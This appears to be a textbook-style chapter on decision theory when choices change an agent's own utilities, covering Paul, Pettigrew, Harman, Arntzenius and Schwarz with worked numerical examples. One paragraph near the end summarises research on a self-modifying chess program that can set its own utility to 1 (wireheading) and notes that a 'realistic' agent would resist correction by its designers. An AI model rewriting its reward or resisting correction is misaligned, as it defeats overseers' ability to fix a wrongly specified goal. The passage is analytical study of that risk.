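Redescription works less well when a person cares about the valuing itself. Someone may want a career that matters to her without wanting anything that would result from its mattering. Skow considered a similar redescription of a man who wants to be badly off, on which he really wants none of his ordinary desires to be satisfied. But Skow thought it somewhat strained to deny that a self-loathing man who knows what welfare is could want his own to be negative.

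Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, excludes the circle from the start. His agent assigns probabilities to the decision situations she may be in later, including the beliefs and desires she may have by then. But her utility function covers only her acts and other events, so it can't assign a number to how much she will value something. Spohn found this restriction plausible. In place of utilities, his agent judges some of her possible future points of view superior to others, some inferior and some incomparable. A man who has given up smoking may refuse a cigarette that he would enjoy, because he is afraid of becoming addicted again. The violinist could perhaps judge that the self who cares about music has the superior point of view, but she couldn't work out from that whether caring about music is worth more than 4.

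## When the choice changes the agent's utility function

The violinist couldn't assign a utility to her career because its value depended on how she would come to value it. In other decisions every utility is definite, but the agent's choice may change her utility function. Suppose a woman must decide whether to stay in her home town or move to another country. She is certain of all the utilities in this table.

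| | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 6 | 4 |
| **Later, if she stays** | 6 | 4 |
| **Later, if she leaves** | 6 | 9 |

Staying won't change what she cares about. Living abroad will, and afterwards she will value having left at 9.

By her present utilities she should stay, since 6 is more than 4. But if she judges each choice by the utilities she would have after making it, she should leave, since 9 is more than 6. Jaynes's last step tells her to minimize expected loss, without specifying whether the losses are those of the person choosing or those of the person who will live with the choice. She could compromise by giving her later self a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and her present self the rest:

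$$\text{leaving}=4(1-w)+9w=4+5w,\qquad \text{staying}=6(1-w)+6w=6$$

Leaving is then better when $w$ is above 0.4. There is no uncertainty in the example, so no probability could supply the weight.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul drew attention to such decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An *epistemically transformative* experience teaches a person something she can learn only by having that kind of experience, such as what Vegemite tastes like to her. A *personally transformative* experience changes what she values, and so changes her utility function. Becoming a parent may do both.

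Paul argued that someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't use decision theory to decide whether to try it, because she doesn't know what utility the taste has for her. Richard Pettigrew answered in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, that she can treat her own utility as one more unknown. If a person enters a room where she will either gain or lose £5, she doesn't know the utility of entering, but she can assign probabilities to the two results. With Vegemite she may be unable even to list the possible tastes. She can still assign probabilities to the possible utilities:

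$$V(a)=\sum_u u\,P(\text{the utility of }a\text{ is }u)$$

In Pettigrew's example, the utility of the taste might be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. If all five are equally probable, tasting has an expected utility of −18, so the agent should leave the jar closed if not tasting has a utility of 0.

Pettigrew himself raised the objection that fifteen possible tastes may have a utility of −50 and only one a utility of −100. If each of the other utilities also belongs to a single taste, spreading probability evenly over the tastes gives an expected utility of about −42. He replied that this problem affects every use of the principle of indifference. He is right, as the example of the machine with an unknown defect rate showed. Most people have better evidence about Vegemite anyway, because they have watched their friends eat it.

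Other people's reports are less helpful about parenthood, because parents are under pressure to say that they love it. Pettigrew pointed out that Bayes' theorem can allow for this. Suppose 95 per cent of parents who value parenthood highly say that they do, and 80 per cent of the others say the same. One favourable report then raises the probability that the parent values it highly from 0.5 to only about 0.54. Paul also doubted that a person can tell which other parents resemble her closely enough for their reports to be relevant. That makes her probabilities harder to find, but she can still have them.

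The woman deciding whether to leave doesn't need to know exactly what living abroad would be worth to her. If she thinks it equally likely to be worth 5 or 13 to her later self, the average is still 9 and the critical weight is still 0.4. But she can't find out which utility function to use by learning more about these numbers. Pettigrew agreed with Paul that personal transformation is a problem for anyone who wants decision theory to justify choices. It isn't a problem for a theorist who wants only consistent preferences, because the woman can consistently prefer either to stay or to leave.

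### How much weight later utilities deserve

In a second post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew compared three cases in which a person knows that his utilities will change over 20 years.

- For £100, he can join a 20-year waiting list for a water park that he would love now but will no longer enjoy when his turn comes. Pettigrew thought he shouldn't join.
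- He expects his views on immigration to become illiberal, and he can choose now the policy that his country will adopt in 20 years. Pettigrew thought he should choose the liberal policy.
- He can accept a dream job that starts in 20 years and will end a new friendship. He now prefers the job, but by then he will prefer the friendship. Here Pettigrew thought that both sets of utilities matter.

He explained these judgments by dividing utility into three parts. Passing pleasures count at the value they have when they occur. Friendships and careers count at the value the person gives them at each time from now on. What the person takes to be objectively right counts only according to their present judgment. Total utility is the sum of these contributions.

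On this account, the weight on the woman's later self depends on why living abroad would come to be worth 9 to her. If she would acquire a taste for the food and the climate, her later utilities should have full weight, and she should leave. If she would come to approve of a government that she now considers unjust, her later utilities should have no weight. If the reason is friendships, the weight should be the fraction of her remaining life in which she will have the later values. If she has 40 years to live and her values change after four, the weight is 0.9. If she has ten years to live and her values change after seven, the weight is 0.3, and she should stay.

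Many changes of value don't fit neatly into one of these parts. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Conservation work would suit her fairly well and leave her values as they are. Police work would frustrate her at first, but it would make her value conformity much more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. How much her later values count depends partly on whether conformity is a taste, a commitment or a moral view, and deciding which it is requires a judgment about values.

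One could avoid weights by assuming that Aneri always values the same thing, which is getting whatever she prefers at the time. This works well for someone ordering Friday's dessert on Monday who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays. But it implies that Aneri should join the police, however much her values would change and however small the gain. Pettigrew objected that this gives her present values too little protection. The rule also implies that it is irrational for Chinara to write a novel if she will long to have written it throughout the years of writing but lose interest once it is finished, because she never has the finished book while she wants it. Yet writing it seems perfectly rational.

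Another proposal is to follow the values one would like to have. Giang values seriousness and cares nothing for frivolity, but he wishes he cared about frivolity a little. On this proposal, that wish gives him a reason to spend time with a friend who cares about it. The proposal doesn't help if such wishes change too. The woman may be glad now that she is attached to her home town, and just as glad later that she has outgrown it. Pettigrew also rejected the idea that there is one correct utility function for her to adopt, because it requires an implausibly strong form of objectivism about value.

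His own rule averages the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves:

$$V(a)=\sum_s P_a(s)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a)$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is her present probability for state $s$, supposing she does $a$, and each state includes a full history of her utility functions. $U_{s,i}(a)$ is the utility that her self at time $i$ in that history gives to doing $a$ in that state, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ sum to 1. The formula with $w$ is the special case with one present self and one later self.

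Giving weight to past selves can change the result. Suppose that as a student the woman valued leaving at 8 and staying at 2. With weights of 0.2 for the student, 0.5 for her present self and 0.3 for her later self, leaving scores 6.3 and staying scores 5.2. If she gives the student no weight and keeps the other two weights in the same proportion, $w$ is 0.375 and she should stay. Some people will think an ambition she has given up deserves no weight. Pettigrew's example of someone with an abandoned ambition is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now wants only to study physics. A band invites her to join on the day a university offers her a place.

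The rule averages utilities from her whole life but uses only her present probabilities. Pettigrew's reason is that she can treat her other selves' beliefs as evidence. If someone deciding for a group takes account of everyone else's beliefs and then uses his own, the others have no grounds for complaint, because he has tried his best to reach the truth, which they all wanted. They would have grounds for complaint if he used only his own utilities. Jaynes drew a similar contrast between priors and loss functions.

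Pettigrew accepted that his rule's answer can depend on how finely one describes the states, though he thought he could solve this problem. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. His utilities for the two possibilities will shift as he learns more about her, but his expected utility for being her father will always be 2, compared with 1 for not adopting. If he treats the two possibilities as a single state, he should adopt. But if he treats them as separate states and averages over his selves, adopting scores 0.

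The figure of 0 depends on a mistake in the probabilities. The calculation assigns probability 1/6 to a history in which he becomes certain that Sophie is an extrovert although she is an introvert, and another 1/6 to the reverse. If his beliefs respond to evidence as the example describes, these histories have probability zero. With the correct probabilities, adopting scores 2 on the finer description too. In general, if the weights are the same in every state, the two descriptions can disagree only when a person's tastes at some time are correlated with facts that his beliefs at that time don't reflect. That could happen, but much less often than the example suggests.

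### Comparing utilities across time

Weighting the selves also requires that their utilities be on the same scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures a person's utilities at one time, and it leaves the unit and the zero point open. If she leaves, the woman will prefer having left to having stayed, and she will make all the same choices whether we write her utilities as 9 and 6 or as 4.5 and 3. But on the halved scale, leaving scores

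$$4(1-w)+4.5w=4+0.5w$$

which is less than 6 for every weight up to 1. She should now stay even if only her later self counts.

This halves the scale only for the self who has left. The self who stays has the same utility function as the woman has now, so there is no reason to rescale it. If we halved both later scales, staying would score $6-3w$ and leaving would be better when $w$ is above 4/7. Moving the zero point also affects the comparison. If we subtract 3 from both utilities of the self who has left, they become 6 and 3, and leaving never scores more than staying.

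Pettigrew noted that his rule needs a common utility scale, and that some philosophers think utilities can't be compared between one person's selves any more than between different people. A simple convention gives every self's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. In this example, leaving can then never beat staying, because staying already has a utility of 1 for both her present self and the self who stays. The convention assumes that every self cares equally about getting her favourite outcome, which could be false. The woman might be nearly indifferent now but passionately attached to her new country later.

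Using money to compare the two differences in utility requires an assumption about how much a pound is worth to her at each time. Suppose she would pay £2,000 now to stay at home, and after leaving she would pay £3,000 to have left. If a pound is worth the same to her at both times, the differences are in the ratio of 2 to 3, as in the original table. But if living abroad will make her care half as much about money, the £3,000 represents a difference of only 1.5, which gives the halved scale. The same difficulty arises in Savage's theorem when the value of a prize might vary between states.

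She could also ask whether she would rather be the contented person who stayed or the contented person who left, each with their own values. That is a reasonable question, but she has to answer it with her present preferences, which may favour the person more like her now.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle such decisions by predicting how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009) begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with a case where this works well. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realized she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work.

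The same reasoning goes wrong for a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. If she has one, she will love it and won't wish she had waited. Harman thought this later preference entirely reasonable, even if the mother accepts that her life would have gone much better had she waited. But the later preference isn't a reason to have a child at fourteen, because she doesn't yet love anyone who wouldn't exist if she waited.

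Harman made the same argument about parents who must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, they will probably come to love the deaf adult their child becomes, whose character will have been shaped by deafness, and they won't wish for a different person. She held that they should still choose the implant. Her conclusion depends on her view that deafness is a significant disadvantage, which many deaf people reject. The argument about the fourteen-year-old doesn't depend on that view.

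She argued against a principle she called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects her knowledge and judgment to be no worse by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle about belief is more plausible. A person who will know more tomorrow should treat tomorrow's beliefs as an expert's, because she is trying to believe what is true on both days and the truth won't have changed. But she may love different people by then, and that can change what it is reasonable for her to prefer.

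The woman with the two towns will be glad whichever choice she makes. If she leaves, she will prefer having left by 3 units, and if she stays, she will prefer having stayed by 2. Harman rejected the idea that people should choose whatever they would be more glad to have done. In Harman's example, Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, because people rarely feel strongly about having been prudent. She would be more glad to have had the child, but that doesn't make having it the better choice.

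An agent can also regret either choice. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards above the level of the book. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and will wish she had written it.

Harman concluded that future gladness is evidence about a choice, and that the strength of the evidence depends on what causes the gladness. The woman has a reason to leave if she would be glad to have left because the work abroad is better than any at home. But if her gladness would come from a husband she wouldn't otherwise have met, her later refusal to imagine life without him is no reason to go. She can count a probable happy marriage as a benefit of leaving, but she should also count the happy marriage she would probably have if she stayed.

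### The desire machine

If a change of desires is good whenever it leaves a person with more satisfied desires, the best change would make her want whatever happens. *The Desire Machine* imagines a device that does this by minor brain surgery. She comes out approving of everything in the world, with no motivation to change it, and becomes lethargic. The paper takes it as clear that entering the machine would be bad for her. Yet a theory that equates well-being with satisfied desires implies that she should enter, because all her desires would then be satisfied.

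Judging the change by her earlier desires avoids this result, but it seems to rule out almost every change. If she stops wanting something, she will stop trying to get it, so her earlier desires count against losing any of them. For example, this standard implies that adults should have kept their childhood ambitions.

Taking a weighted average of her current and later utilities can still make entering the machine better. Suppose she now values life after the machine at 0 and would later value it at 100, while both selves value the alternative at 6. Entering is then better if her later utility has a weight above 0.06. At any smaller positive weight, a machine that produced strong enough desires would have the same effect. An upper limit on each self's utility would prevent this, but someone would have to set it.

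The paper considers whether coherence could rule out the machine. Plausible norms of coherence forbid wanting both a thing and its opposite, or wanting a thing while wishing not to want it. A person who follows these norms might accept only changes that extend or reconcile her existing desires. The paper objects that growing up is not a failure of rationality, even though an adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. A person with no desires would also be perfectly coherent, but she would be better off with some.

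The paper's own solution is that desires can be more or less *fitting*, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. Satisfying a desire then contributes to well-being in proportion to how desirable its object is. After using the machine, the person wants every injustice that occurs, but satisfying such desires adds little to her well-being. If this reduces the 100 to 5, she should stay out of the machine whatever the weight. The standard for fittingness can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. But it can't come from the person's actual desires, because its purpose is to judge them. To accept this solution, someone who holds that only desires determine what is good for a person would have to give up part of that view.

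In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed the corresponding choice for an artificial agent that can rewrite its own utility function. Their example is a chess program that receives rewards between 0 and 1 and finds a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens. They compared three ways of valuing the future, all using the same probabilities for how the environment responds to actions. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it gives the command. A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and refrains, because it foresees that its altered self would have no reason to play well. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present utility function, but it is indifferent because it predicts its future moves as though the change wouldn't affect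 them. Suppose each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the program expects an average reward of 0.5 if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops. The hedonistic agent values giving the command at 10 and refraining at 5, the realistic agent values them at 1 and 5, and the ignorant agent values both at 5. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy makes only changes that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. They noted that this is a disadvantage if the designers specified that function wrongly, because the agent will resist correction.

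### Desire Reflection

Reflection for Desires, the principle that Harman rejected, concerns preferences that a person expects to have. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, formulated a numerical principle that also covers cases where she is unsure what she will want. He called it Desire Reflection. If $D_1(X)$ is the desirability of $X$ to her now and $D_2(X)$ its desirability to her later, then

$$D_1(X)=E_1[D_2(X)]$$

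Present desirability must equal the present expectation of future desirability. The model for this is Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle for belief, which in Arntzenius's version is

$$P_1(X)=E_1[P_2(X)]$$

The warehouse robot satisfies the principle for belief. Its probability for a bad batch is 1/11. Testing one widget will raise this to 1/6 with probability 2/11 or lower it to 2/27 with probability 9/11, and the weighted average is 1/11. The robot also satisfies Desire Reflection. With a utility of −12 for shipping a bad batch, accepting is worth about −1.09 now. After the test it will be worth −2 or about −0.89, which average to about −1.09 with the same weights. The averages match the current values because the utility of −12 stays fixed and the possible new probabilities average to the old one.

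A change of taste alters the utilities themselves, and the rules of probability don't require the later utilities to average out to the present ones. If the woman is certain that she will leave, she expects to value leaving above staying, although she now prefers staying. Arntzenius didn't assume that we can compare desirabilities across time, so he required only that some permissible choice of scales satisfy the equation. No choice of scales can do so here, because changing the unit or the zero point never reverses an order. If she is unsure whether she will leave, however, the requirement may be too easy to meet. Suppose she gives each choice a probability of 1/2. If we multiply the utilities of the self who stays by 3.5, and then subtract 7.5 from all the later utilities, the averages are exactly her present utilities, 6 for staying and 4 for leaving. But there is no good reason to rescale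 the utilities of a self whose values haven't changed.

Desire Reflection forbids a person from wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that in the morning she will want an orange for that lunch instead. She may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow, provided that she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch. Arntzenius argued that a merchant could exploit someone who violates Desire Reflection. She might pay 10 cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. He admitted that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still found the pattern worrying.

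Violating Desire Reflection is less worrying when the expected change concerns something important. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. He violates Desire Reflection, but he needn't be confused about anything, and he may want a binding commitment because he expects his preferences to change.

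For his main argument, Arntzenius needed only *Weak Desire Reflection*, the weaker principle that merely learning new evidence shouldn't produce a violation of Desire Reflection. If a friend starts with the same beliefs and utilities as you, learns something more, and may tell you only what to do, you should surely follow her advice. A future self who differs from you only in having more information is in the same position.

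He then argued that evidential decision theory violates this weaker principle in Newcomb's problem. In his version, the opaque box holds either \$10 or nothing, the second box holds \$1, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Mary types her choice into a computer. She sees what is in the opaque box before she receives any money, but by then she is no longer sure what she typed. Suppose that beforehand she considers the opaque box equally likely to hold \$10 or nothing.

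| | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidential value before she looks** | 9 | 2 |
| **Value after seeing an empty box** | 0 | 1 |
| **Value after seeing \$10** | 10 | 11 |
| **Average of the two later values** | 5 | 6 |

Whatever Mary sees, she will hope that she chose both boxes, and she knows this when she chooses only one. The averages differ from the evidential values because evidential decision theory uses the probability of the contents given the act. When a person learns something, her possible new probabilities for a proposition average to the old one, but her conditional probabilities generally don't. Causal decision theory uses the unconditional probabilities of the contents, so it values the two choices at 5 and 6 from the start.

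Wolfgang Schwarz replied in a 2008 blog post, also called *Desire Reflection*, that Mary's change of attitude needn't be a sign of irrationality. In his example, which has no predictor, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for \$1 that gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning \$1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. Buying is worth \$499 and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should buy. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought the ticket, she learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy it, because she would then have \$1 more. Buying was still right, even though she could foresee this hope with certainty.

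Schwarz accepted a different principle for desire, which uses conditional desirability instead of an average:

$$D_1(X\mid D_2(X)=x)=x$$

$X$ should have desirability $x$ for the agent now, on the supposition that it will have that desirability for her after she has learned more. Mary satisfies this principle, because not buying a ticket will be worth \$1,000 to her if and only if she wins, and winning without a ticket is already worth \$1,000 to her. Schwarz showed that the principle follows from the corresponding one for belief when only new evidence changes the agent's attitudes. The version with averages doesn't follow, because the desirability of an act isn't generally the average of its desirabilities given each possible piece of news, weighted by how probable the news is.

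The lottery shows that predictable regret of this kind can be harmless, so Arntzenius can't show that evidential decision theory is wrong just by pointing to it. But buying the ticket helps to determine whether Mary wins, so nobody could show her the result before she decides. If she wins, she has no reason to wish she had saved the dollar, because without the ticket she almost certainly wouldn't have won. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so someone could show them to her before she chooses, and she would then take both boxes whichever decision theory she followed.
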